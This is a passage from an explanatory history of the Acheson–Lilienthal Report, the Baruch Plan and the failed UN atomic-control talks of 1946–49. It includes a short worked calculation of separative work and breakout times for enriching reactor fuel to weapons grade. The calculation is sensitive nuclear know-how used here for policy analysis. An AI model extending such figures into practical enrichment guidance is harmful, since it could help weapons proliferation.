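If it starts from 4 per cent reactor fuel, it can stop when its waste has the same uranium-235 content as natural uranium. It then needs only 27 kilograms of fuel, and the work is 1.8 + 127.3 − 79.4, or about 50 units. Reducing the waste to 0.3 per cent uranium-235 would save about 3 kilograms of fuel but raise the work to 65 units.

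| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in waste | Feed for 1 kg at 90 per cent | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3 per cent | 218 kg | 193 units |
| 4 per cent fuel | 0.711 per cent | 27 kg | 50 units |

Making the 27 kilograms of fuel had already taken the other 143 units of work. If the ADA had leased out fuel like this, it would have done about three-quarters of the enrichment needed for a bomb before the fuel left its plant.

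This matters for breakout, when a country leaves or breaks an agreement and races to build a weapon before others can respond. A country with a plant that can do 5,000 units of work a year would need about 50 weeks to make 25 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium. If it started from about 680 kilograms of 4 per cent fuel, it would need 13 weeks. The real times would be longer, because these figures leave out the time to convert the fuel chemically, adjust the plant and build the bomb.

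The calculation supports the twelve scientists' warning that denaturing fuel causes much less delay when a country already has an enrichment plant. The consultants' plan would have allowed this, because the ADA would have put enrichment plants in the major powers to keep a balance between them. A government that seized both the plant and its leased fuel might have had bomb material in well under the year the consultants were counting on. The plants of the 1940s were slow to adjust to a new level of enrichment, which would have caused some delay. Keeping large stocks of fuel away from countries with enrichment plants would have been safer, but the consultants did not propose this.

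### What the consultants left open

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report left many practical questions to the diplomats who would write the charter. These included what to pay governments and companies for their mines, which mines to work when the world did not need them all, and how to fund the ADA at the start. The diplomats would also have to settle who could reclassify a safe activity as dangerous. Reclassification could have been expensive for a country that had already built power stations under a licence.

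The largest gap in the plan was the fate of the American bombs. Once the plan was in full operation, no country could legally own atomic weapons. But the consultants did not say when the United States would give up its bombs, or whether it would dismantle them or transfer them to the ADA. Acheson explained in his letter that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs when it proposed the ADA, or even when the ADA began work. It would have to stop at some later stage, which the US government would choose "in the light of all the facts of the world situation". In November, Bush and Groves, two of the committee's members, had suggested the modest gesture of storing new material as bars, but the committee did not include even that. Other countries would have had to accept the plan without knowing when the American monopoly would end.

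The consultants also proposed no penalties. The Department of Energy attributes this to their wish to avoid any sign of mistrust towards the Soviet Union. Wu adds that Conant had told them to leave sanctions to the Security Council, and that one consultant thought it would be presumptuous for technical advisers to discuss them. In private, they expected a violation to lead to war. Acheson and Conant described the ADA as mainly a warning device, which would alert other countries, while they still had time to act, that someone had started building a bomb. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the American plan to the United Nations, thought a warning was not enough.

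## How did the Baruch Plan change the proposal, and what happened at the United Nations?

Bernard Baruch kept most of the consultants' design but added penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union answered with a plan to ban the bomb first and work out the controls later. Large majorities at the United Nations backed the American plan for three years, but the Soviet government never accepted it.

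### Baruch's appointment

President Truman named Baruch as the American delegate to the UNAEC on 18 March 1946, ten days before the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune on Wall Street, and had advised presidents of both parties. Wu concludes that Truman chose him mainly for his political standing, because many in Congress feared that the administration would give away atomic secrets. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once he had given written assurances that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and sign nothing without the consent of Congress.

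Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he fully accepted the job only after Truman and Byrnes convinced him that his own views would count. His team included the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, the mining engineer Fred Searls and the former newspaper editor Herbert Swope. He also asked Acheson's committee and the five consultants to stay on, but they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose his policy. Hancock did not want the consultants anyway, because he thought scientists were too inflexible for international politics. As a result, the ADA's designers met only occasionally with the team that would negotiate it.

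### Three plans compared

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, at the UNAEC's first meeting. Most of the fourteen points in his speech came from the consultants, though he warned that the public had overestimated denaturing.

Baruch was less definite than the consultants about who would own the mines. In his speech, the ADA would bring the world's uranium and thorium under its "dominion", and the form of control would depend on the geology and economics of each kind of deposit. He also wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing private and corporate arrangements. This left room for private mines without requiring them, so Zaidi and Dafoe go further than the speech when they write that he shifted mining and refining to private industry. Allowing private mines would have weakened one of the consultants' main safeguards, because a mine not run by the ADA would no longer have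 been a violation in itself. Inspectors would have had to check who had permission to dig and where the ore went.

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet proposals five days later. Under his draft treaty, states would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would then have another three months to pass laws punishing violators. Gromyko also proposed two committees, which the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) described in a cable. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would study how to prevent the harmful use of atomic energy, including methods of policing production and a system of sanctions.

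| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of mines | ADA owns or leases the deposits and does all the mining | ADA has "dominion" over the ore; the form of control varies by deposit | No international ownership |
| Private firms | May carry out safe activities, licensed through their governments | The same, with as little interference as possible in existing businesses | Not covered |
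| Order of stages | Control of ore first, then plants, then weapons work | A survey of ore among the first steps; the charter fixes the rest | Ban and destruction of bombs first, then a control system |
| Punishment | None specified | Certain and immediate penalties for listed offences | National laws; a committee to study international sanctions |
| Veto | Not settled | No veto to protect violators | Veto stays |
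| When American bombs go | At a late stage, not specified | After controls and penalties are working; no date | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

The Soviet proposals were much less detailed than the American ones. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who thought they "constituted no plan at all" because they stated principles and left the form of control vague. This is a fair description of the June 1946 proposals, but the Soviet Union filled in some of the gaps a year later.

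### Could the United Nations punish a great power?

Baruch thought that an agreement without certain punishment would fail. He listed five offences:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
2. possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb without permission
3. seizing a plant or other property that the ADA owned or licensed
4. wilfully interfering with the ADA's work
5. running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

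Baruch let governments choose the penalties and suggested that they could also hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the penalties could have included an atomic attack, though Baruch did not mention one in his speech.

Baruch wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over penalties, but only for atomic violations. He argued there would be no time for a long debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized an ADA plant on its soil could build one in 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

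Acheson had objected to the veto clause before Baruch announced the plan. If a great power broke the treaty, other countries could force it to stop only by going to war or threatening to. They could do so whether or not the Security Council approved, and its approval would not make the war any easier. Acheson therefore thought that the clause added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject it. The newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann made a similar argument in public that June. So did Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and a former vice-president, in a letter to Truman in July. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and call the point about the veto "probably strategically worthless".

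The critics were right about the case that worried everyone most, a violation by the United States or the Soviet Union. But removing the veto could have mattered when the violator was a smaller country. Colombia's delegate, Eduardo Zuleta Ángel, pointed out in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting* (1947) that a permanent member could also use its veto to protect another state. The system would then work only against the countries least likely to succeed in building a bomb. If a great power could not block the vote, the Council might have imposed sanctions on its ally without starting a world war.

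The clause would also have given countries clearer legal grounds for acting early. The Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and building a secret bomb factory is not obviously an armed attack. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the UNAEC's members eventually dealt with this problem another way, by agreeing that a grave violation might itself give rise to the right of self-defence. If so, countries could have acted lawfully even after a veto, and Baruch would have had less need to abolish the veto.

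The Soviet Union had a strong reason to keep the veto because it could expect to lose most votes. Of the twelve countries on the UNAEC, only Poland regularly took its side. Gromyko avoided the word "veto" on 19 June, according to the Australian cable, but he told the commission to resist any attempt to weaken the unanimity of the great powers.

The dispute later narrowed. By December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had accepted that inspectors could make their everyday decisions by majority vote. In February 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that violators "should not be left unpunished". The two governments then disagreed only about whether a permanent member could veto punishment. Since no vote could have made it safe to punish a nuclear-armed great power, Baruch could have offered to drop the point in return for something more useful, such as stronger inspection rights.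 Moscow might have refused, but he would have lost little by trying.

### Who had to go first?

Wallace's letter discussed the order of the stages at greater length. The United States had bombs, factories that could make more, long-range bombers and bases around the world. The Soviet Union, he wrote, had only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had progressed or how much uranium and thorium it had. Under the American plan, Moscow would show both cards at the start, and the United States would then decide whether to go on with the game. Wallace asked how Americans would have responded if the positions had been reversed. He thought they would have made a counterproposal for the record while working as fast as possible on a bomb of their own.

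Wallace wanted the United States to commit in advance to destroying its bombs and sharing its knowledge, either on fixed dates or after other countries had taken specified steps. His letter became public in September, and Truman dismissed him a few days later, after a quarrel over Wallace's speech on policy towards the Soviet Union.

Baruch replied that Wallace had misread the plan. The United States would not decide when to move from one stage to the next, because the treaty would set out the stages or the method of moving between them. Baruch was correct: he had included this provision in his June speech, and the UNAEC later recommended that the commission itself, not the American government, determine when each stage was complete.

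Zaidi and Dafoe find a "hidden U.S. veto" in the plan's fixed order of stages, since the Americans would have given up little in the early stages and could have abandoned the process halfway through. This advantage was already present in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which also began with raw materials. Baruch made punishment stricter but left the sequence roughly unchanged.

The American case for keeping the bombs rested partly on the imbalance between the two armies, which had worried Bush. The US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946 and had about 1.4 million left at the end of June. Baruch told the UNAEC that a country "must have more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon. He also thought earlier attempts at simple renunciation had failed because nothing enforced them. Zuleta Ángel, whose country had no bombs, agreed that nobody could fairly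 ask the Americans to destroy theirs before an effective system of inspection and penalties existed.

Gromyko gave the fullest reply in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that control made sense only as a way to carry out a ban, so states had to agree on the ban first. Some delegates had objected that a country might break the ban. He answered that any treaty could be broken, and that governments signed treaties all the time. The comparison was weak because breaking a trade agreement did not give a country the means to destroy its partners' cities.

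However, the Gromyko Plan would have required the United States to give up less than Americans feared. It banned atomic weapons but not the production of uranium-235 and plutonium, so the United States could have kept the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the skills to make new bombs if the treaty collapsed. This also made the plan unsafe for everyone else, because a country could have produced bomb material openly under the treaty, and nobody would have had the right to check how the material was used until the control system existed.

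Delay gave the United States time to test and build more bombs. It exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, while the UNAEC was meeting. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the combined American and Soviet stockpile, which was entirely American until 1949, grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. A temporary halt to production might have made the American order of steps easier to accept, but Baruch offered to stop making bombs only when the control system was operating.

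### From the first speeches to Molotov's reply

In the first debate, on 19 June, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all supported the American approach. Britain approved of the penalties because it recognized that the plan involved risks. The Canadian delegate backed Baruch on the veto but advised the commission not to spend too much time on procedure so early. He wanted it to concentrate on what members had to agree on before any authority could exist, such as the exchange of basic science.

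The United States explained its plan further in three memoranda in early July. Later that month Gromyko told one of the UNAEC's committees that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". According to a press report, *Atomic Energy Control*, when he was then asked to explain his own plan, he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, that no inspection could guarantee peace, and that the only real guarantee was cooperation between nations. He would leave any sanctions to the Security Council.

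With the political talks stuck, the delegates asked the UNAEC's Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible. The scientists agreed to leave politics out of their answer. They worked mainly from published American documents, including the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and Henry Smyth's official account of the wartime bomb project. They examined each step in the production of atomic energy to identify where someone could divert or steal material.

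The committee reported at the start of October that it found no basis in the available facts for supposing that effective control was "not technologically feasible". This cautious finding did not show that control would work, and the committee did not recommend any particular safeguards. The Soviet member called even these conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because the information was incomplete. He had a point, since the United States had supplied most of the information and was still keeping the details of its plants and weapons secret. Still, the report gave both sides a common technical basis, and the *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) adopted its conclusions.

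Molotov took the argument to the General Assembly on 29 October. He accused the United States of using the Baruch Plan to protect its monopoly, and warned that other countries would eventually have atomic bombs too. He proposed a general reduction of armaments, starting with a ban on atomic weapons. On 14 December the Assembly adopted a compromise resolution that called for both a ban and international control as part of wider disarmament. The resolution did not settle which should come first, so each side could cite it. Gromyko used it for years afterwards as evidence that the United Nations had already chosen a ban.

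### The vote of 30 December 1946

On 13 November the UNAEC had decided to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. Baruch submitted recommendations on 5 December and pressed for a vote on them. He had reason to hurry because Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands were about to leave the Security Council and would therefore lose their seats on the UNAEC. Gromyko said on 17 December that he needed more time to study the text, and took no part in the discussion for almost two weeks. A working committee approved all the recommendations except the clauses on the veto, which it left to the full commission.

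Gromyko returned on 30 December with three main objections: the report did not place the control system firmly under the Security Council, its proposals on the veto amounted to changing the Charter, and it did not make a ban the first step. He asked the commission to go through Baruch's recommendations item by item. The Australian delegation complained that this would take everyone back to where they had been in June.

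The Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto clauses separately but then dropped the idea. This may have been a missed opportunity, because a separate vote would have shown how much of the rest of the report the Soviet Union was prepared to accept, which neither Baruch's motion nor Gromyko's speech made clear. Poland's delegate, Oskar Lange, praised the work on the basic issues but would not vote for a report that the five great powers did not all support.

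The UNAEC adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), which reprinted the start of the report, confirms that it was in the UNAEC. The ten votes and two abstentions also match the UNAEC's twelve members, not the Security Council's eleven. The chairman sent the report to the Council the next day. No country had a veto in the UNAEC, so the Soviet abstention could not stop the report there. Abstaining avoided an open break and left Moscow free to block the plan in the Council.

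The ten countries had agreed on the outline of a treaty but had not written one. They wanted a single agreement covering both the ban and the controls, with an international agency to manage the plants producing uranium-235 and plutonium. The agency would report serious violations to the Security Council, the General Assembly and the countries in the treaty, and no veto would protect a wilful violator. Kihss called the result a triumph for the American plan. It was a diplomatic success for Baruch, but a plan to control Soviet atomic energy could not work without Soviet consent. Baruch and his team resigned soon afterwards, saying that Warren Austin, the American representative on the Security Council, should take over.

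### The Soviet inspection proposals of 1947

The Security Council discussed the report in February and March 1947. Gromyko proposed twelve amendments, and the Australian delegate, Paul Hasluck, thought a few had merit. The Council could not agree and returned the subject to the UNAEC on 10 March.

One amendment concerned the order of the stages. The Soviet Union wanted international inspection of every plant producing nuclear fuel to begin as soon as the treaty took effect. That would have opened the American plants to inspection immediately, whereas the American plan began with the mines. As Gromyko later described it, his delegation then accepted two changes that other countries suggested. The control agency would have to exist before inspection began, and inspection of mines and plants would start at the same time. These changes would have met much of Wallace's complaint, since both countries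 would have revealed what they had at the same time. They would not have settled what to do about the bombs, and the Soviet Union still wanted states to keep their own mines and factories.

Gromyko complained that whenever his delegation raised the subject of dates, the Americans answered that the stages were a separate question for later. He was not a neutral witness, but none of the UNAEC's three reports included a timetable. Baruch had been right that the treaty would set the stages. But in two years of talks, the United States and its supporters never showed the Soviet Union what those stages would be, so Moscow could not calculate how long the American monopoly would last under the plan.

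On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union offered its first detailed system of control. According to the American government chronology *Disarmament Negotiations*, the Soviet Union proposed one treaty to ban atomic weapons and another to create an international control commission with limited rights of inspection, subject to the Security Council's veto. Inspectors would periodically visit mines and plants and check their accounts. They could also carry out special investigations of suspected violations, but could only make recommendations to governments and to the Council.

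This was a real change from the previous July, when Gromyko had played down inspection. But it was close to the system of inspecting national plants that the five consultants had rejected. A speaker defending the majority plan told the UN General Assembly in 1949 that no inspection of such plants could be stronger than "the good faith and intentions" of the countries that owned them. The special investigations might have helped uncover secret plants, but a permanent member could still have blocked any action on what the inspectors found.

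The Soviet Union objected just as strongly to international ownership. Gromyko described the ADA as an international trust that American banks and industrial companies would control. Baruch's plan did not give them that power, since the ADA would have had an international staff and answered to the United Nations. But the Soviet Union had reason to fear that other governments would outvote it. A body like the UNAEC, in which it usually had one ally, could have decided where to build reactors and how much atomic electricity Soviet industry received. Settling the dispute over the veto on punishment would not have removed the conflict over ownership, so even a more flexible American position on the veto might have failed to produce a treaty.

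The UNAEC approved its second report on 11 September 1947 by ten votes to one, with the Soviet Union against and Poland abstaining. The report added detail to the majority plan, including on the powers of the international agency. The Security Council did not discuss the report that year because it was occupied with Palestine and the conflict between India and Pakistan.

### Deadlock and dissolution

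By the spring of 1948 most members of the UNAEC saw no point in continuing. They announced in the *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) that they had reached an impasse and could not prepare a draft treaty. The vote on 17 May was nine to two, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against. Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own seat at the United Nations, had replaced Poland on the commission.

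In June the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the three reports. The US State Department had expected this and had already told its delegation what to do next. Another member of the majority would propose a short resolution that would only send the reports to the General Assembly, and the United States would argue that this was procedural and so not subject to the veto. The argument proved unnecessary, as the UN Security Council's *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948) passed by nine votes to none, with two abstentions.

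That autumn the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the ban come first. It proposed two treaties, one to ban atomic weapons and one to control atomic energy, that would take effect at the same time. This brought the two sides closer on sequence, but the Soviet government still rejected international ownership, and the majority thought the controls it offered were too weak to justify destroying the bombs.

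The Assembly approved the majority plan on 4 November 1948. Wu gives the vote as 40 to 6, with 4 abstentions, and considers the resolution more useful as propaganda than as a step towards agreement, since it bound nobody. In the resolution, *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), the Assembly also asked the five permanent members of the Security Council and Canada to look for a basis for agreement, and told the UNAEC to resume work in the meantime on whatever subjects it considered useful.

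The UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) found very little to do, and on 29 July 1949 its chairman informed the Security Council that it was again at a standstill. The Soviet Union, which had rejected most of the commission's work, now proposed that it continue. On 29 August the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Truman announced the test to the public on 23 September. The test ended the American monopoly, which the American plan had offered to give up in stages.

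In October the six governments reported that they still disagreed about fundamentals. The majority wanted states to give up some sovereignty for security, but the Soviet Union would not let an international body own or manage its plants. The Assembly accepted the suspension of the talks in November. On 11 January 1952 it dissolved the UNAEC and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which would deal with atomic and conventional weapons together.

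## Why was the Atomic Development Authority not adopted?

The plan failed most immediately because the Soviet Union refused to let an international body own its mines and plants. Historians disagree about whether a better American offer could have changed this and whether Washington wanted an agreement at all. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were so many obstacles that removing one or two would probably have made no difference.

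### Would Stalin have built the bomb anyway?

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a secret order to build an atomic bomb. In it, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. The committee was to search for uranium in the Soviet Union, exploit deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, build the factories and produce the bomb. Beria was also to direct spying on foreign atomic work. The programme was almost ten months old when Baruch presented the American plan.

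A government that decides to build a bomb may still be willing to trade it away. The United States kept making bombs while offering to give them up. To show that Stalin would have refused any deal, historians need evidence of what he thought about the negotiations.

Some of that evidence comes from Stalin's telegrams to Molotov in late 1946, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, complained of the delegation's "passive defense" and warned that it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. Molotov asked to add inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later. The timing suggests that Stalin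 accepted inspection in principle to answer criticism. Holloway adds that Stalin's close attention to the wording does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He had negotiated on Stalin's behalf, so his opinion carries some weight. But he also said that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. By his account, then, the Soviet refusal was partly a response to American intentions, and we cannot infer from it what Stalin would have done if he had expected Truman to disarm.

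Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko used American and Soviet archives for their 2008 book *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. They found that Stalin made the bomb his "problem No. 1" and only pretended to cooperate on international control, according to Bischof's review, *The Nuclear Age* (2010). He could let the United Nations talks go ahead because he could use his Security Council veto to block any result he disliked. Another reviewer, in Times Higher Education (2009), concluded that there were "no Henry Stimsons in Moscow". At least one moderate, the former foreign minister Maxim Litvinov, did not set policy, but his advice led Stalin to make some concessions.

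Until the late 1980s, historians could say very little about this. Holloway recalled in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that he had only official statements, vague military writing and whatever the US government released. The telegrams are much better evidence, but most date from the last three months of 1946, when both governments had already taken public positions. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that their account concentrates on the United States because historians have written less about the Soviet side. There is therefore very strong evidence that Stalin wanted a bomb, but weaker evidence that nothing could have changed his mind.

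### How long did Washington expect its monopoly to last?

American officials had less reason to compromise if they expected their country to be the only one with the bomb for decades, but their estimates of how long this would last varied widely. In September 1944 Bush and Conant told Stimson that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. A year later, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) gave a range of four to twenty years. From November 1945 Groves usually said twenty years. The American war plan Pincher assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

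| Who made the estimate | When | Time to a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947–48 |
| Stimson | September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | 1949–65 |
| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually 20 years | About 1965 |
| Acheson's committee | March 1946 | Probably more than 5 years | After March 1951 |
| Pincher war plan | 1946 | About 10 years | 1956 |
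| Actual test | | | August 1949 |

Groves had the most influence on estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, because people assumed that he knew the most secrets. He was confident that it would take a long time, largely because of uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the body through which the United States and Britain bought ore controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. He also believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not process it quickly. But Stalin's order of August 1945 had already provided for mines in Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Few people could question Groves's reasoning, because he treated the effort to buy ore as a state secret. Secrecy rules also stopped Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing for a shorter estimate.

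He also underestimated Soviet industry. In 1948 he compared the two countries to an oxcart and an automobile. The researcher Carl Shulman has since pointed out that the Soviet economy's annual output was roughly 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Spending the same amount over four years would have taken less than 2 per cent of Soviet output. This is a rough comparison, since a country recovering from war could not easily move scarce engineers and machinery into a new industry, but it shows that the Soviet Union could afford the bomb.

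The monopoly was also less powerful than most American officials thought. In January 1946, military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. The planners did not know these figures because the military kept them secret even from its own staff, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were.

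Military leaders opposed giving up the bomb because they did not think the shrinking American army could defend Europe without it. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that there were only two choices, an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its allies. If such weapons were going to exist, he wanted his country to have "the best, the biggest and the most". Zaidi and Dafoe report that most historians think Baruch's team preferred having no agreement to compromising further, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades without an agreement.

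This explains why the Americans bargained so little after June 1946. It is less convincing as an explanation for the whole failure, because the United States did offer a plan that would eventually have ended its monopoly. Better intelligence might not have made Washington more generous. Bush expected a short monopoly and still wanted the country to disarm only by stages. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that reliable news of Soviet progress might instead have strengthened the case for attacking Soviet atomic plants before they produced a bomb.

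### Was the offer too unequal to accept?

The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Baruch Plan let the United States go on making bombs during most of the transition, much as Wallace did in his letter to Truman.

In December 1945 the State Department drafted a more flexible version of Bush's plan, in which countries could start a new stage before finishing the previous one. Byrnes then left out key passages about stages when he presented the proposal in Moscow, but this upset Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them. Washington had therefore chosen the strict order before Baruch joined the negotiations.

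However, any order of steps would have left the country that moved first exposed for a time. Even after demobilisation, the Soviet Union had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers on the European continent. The American and Soviet governments also disagreed about how dangerous this temporary exposure would be.

Craig and Radchenko argue that the Baruch Plan "was never meant to be a serious proposal" that Moscow might accept, and Bischof largely agrees. This may be true of Baruch's team, although the evidence for their motives is mixed. But Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the five consultants who designed the ADA believed it could work.

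The inequality gave Stalin a good reason to reject the American timetable, but it does not explain why he rejected the Authority itself. In late 1948 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that a ban on atomic weapons come first, but it still would not accept international ownership.

### Spies, secrecy and public opinion

In autumn 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The newspaper columnist Drew Pearson made the story public in February 1946, while Acheson's committee was preparing its report. Truman appointed Baruch the next month.

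Craig and Radchenko argue that the scandal made it "political suicide" for Truman to trust the Soviet Union with the bomb. They suspect that J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, leaked the story to stop international control. Zaidi and Dafoe mention Groves as another possible source. Nobody has proved who leaked it, and Carew (2009) complained in a review of Craig and Radchenko's book that they relied too much on this kind of speculation. Historians also disagree about the scandal's effect, and some doubt that spying changed American policy very much.

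The administration still published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report six weeks after the scandal and made a formal offer in June, but the scandal probably affected who would present the offer and how much he could concede. Byrnes had already offended powerful members of Congress by keeping them out of atomic diplomacy, and the administration needed their support for any treaty.

Public opposition to international control was inconsistent. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, but 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October, only 17 per cent favoured control through the UN Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war.

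These answers would have made it hard to win public support for the ADA. People liked the idea of only a promise not to use the bomb, but every serious American plan required disclosure and a new institution. Many people also thought the "atomic secret" was a formula that a spy could steal, although scientists kept telling them that no such formula existed. The scientists had little time to explain the ADA because in 1946 they spent much of their energy lobbying Congress to put the American atomic programme under civilian control.

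Domestic politics can explain why Truman did not make a bolder offer, but it explains very little about Stalin, who did not answer to voters and had ordered the development of an atomic bomb before the spy scandal began.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

The four explanations so far concern the governments of the 1940s. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) proposes a more general one. Inspectors must see enough to show that a country is not cheating, but they may also learn things that would help a rival attack it. Sometimes no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one country and safe enough for the other.

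Their model has one state that might secretly build a weapon and another that watches it. The first state will keep an agreement only if it expects to lose more from cheating than it gains:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

- τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded.
- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in one period.
- S is the total value the agreement creates compared with the punishment for breaking it.
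- W is what the state can expect if it gets the weapon, and V is what it can expect if the other state catches and punishes it.
- k is the cost of the attempt.
- δ is a number below 1 that makes future gains count for less than present ones.

The left side is the reward the cheater would expect to lose, and the right side is what it would expect to gain. Better monitoring raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive. If inspectors learned nothing else of military value, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting the weapon. But greater openness may also help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race. Beyond a certain point, that state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

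In a toy model, an agreement is worth 10 points to a state. Inspection at intensity t, which runs from 0 to 1, detects cheating with probability t, but the state loses 20t points because inspection also exposes other secrets. The state will not accept t above 0.5, where its loss equals the value of the agreement. Its rival will sign only if t is at least 0.7, so no deal is possible. If the state loses only 10t points from exposure, it can accept any t up to 1, and deals are possible from 0.7 to 1.

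| Inspection (t) | Does the rival accept? | State's gain if exposure costs 20t | State's gain if exposure costs 10t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | No | 0 | 5 |
| 0.7 | Yes | −4 | 3 |
| 1.0 | Yes | −10 | 0 |

With the larger loss from exposure, the two could sign only if the agreement were worth at least 14 points. Negotiators could instead look for inspections that expose less, or persuade the rival to accept a smaller chance of detection. The toy case simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model by treating exposure as a fixed loss. In their model, exposure is dangerous because the rival might be unable to resist exploiting it.

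The United States and the Soviet Union both had something to hide in 1946. The United States did not want anyone to discover how few bombs it had. The Soviet Union had reason to worry that a uranium survey would help American planners, who knew so little about Soviet territory that they found it hard to choose targets. Several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its plants.

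The Soviet atomic programme would also have been unusually difficult for foreigners to inspect, because it was the most secret part of a very closed country. An order from Stalin barred even other Soviet organisations from asking about its work without special permission.

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that the five consultants were right to concentrate on materials. Reactors and enrichment plants were large and few, whereas a country could assemble bombs quickly at almost any military base. But the consultants also wanted to reduce national arsenals to zero. That requires more inspection than a limit of a hundred bombs, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any. This helps explain why, in Craig and Radchenko's view, neither government could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other was cheating.

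The same trade-off may have affected the aviation talks at Geneva. Coe and Vaynman argue that Britain resisted thorough inspection because it feared revealing its military weaknesses, while France demanded inspection to ensure German inferiority. Britain's position was not fixed, however, since its own draft convention of 1933 would have allowed investigations inside any country. Governments did limit large warships between the wars, because they could count them through ordinary spying.

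The theory explains the Soviet fear of inspectors in 1946 better than the other explanations do. It does not settle whether Stalin would have signed if inspection had been harmless. He may have wanted a bomb for the status it would give his country, which no inspection system could have provided. The theory also does not explain how a country that already has bombs should give them up, which was the other half of the dispute.

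### Three supposed missed opportunities

Some writers believe an earlier or simpler approach could have worked. *Sharing the Atom Bomb (2020)*, for example, argues that the two governments "might well have reached an agreement" if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson. American policy could plausibly have taken another course at three points.

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project before the weapon was ready, and to start talks on controlling it. In a later open letter, reprinted by the Nuclear Museum, he wrote that early consultation among the wartime allies might have created the trust they needed to cooperate on other matters. He met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August, and left the second meeting thinking he had persuaded the president.

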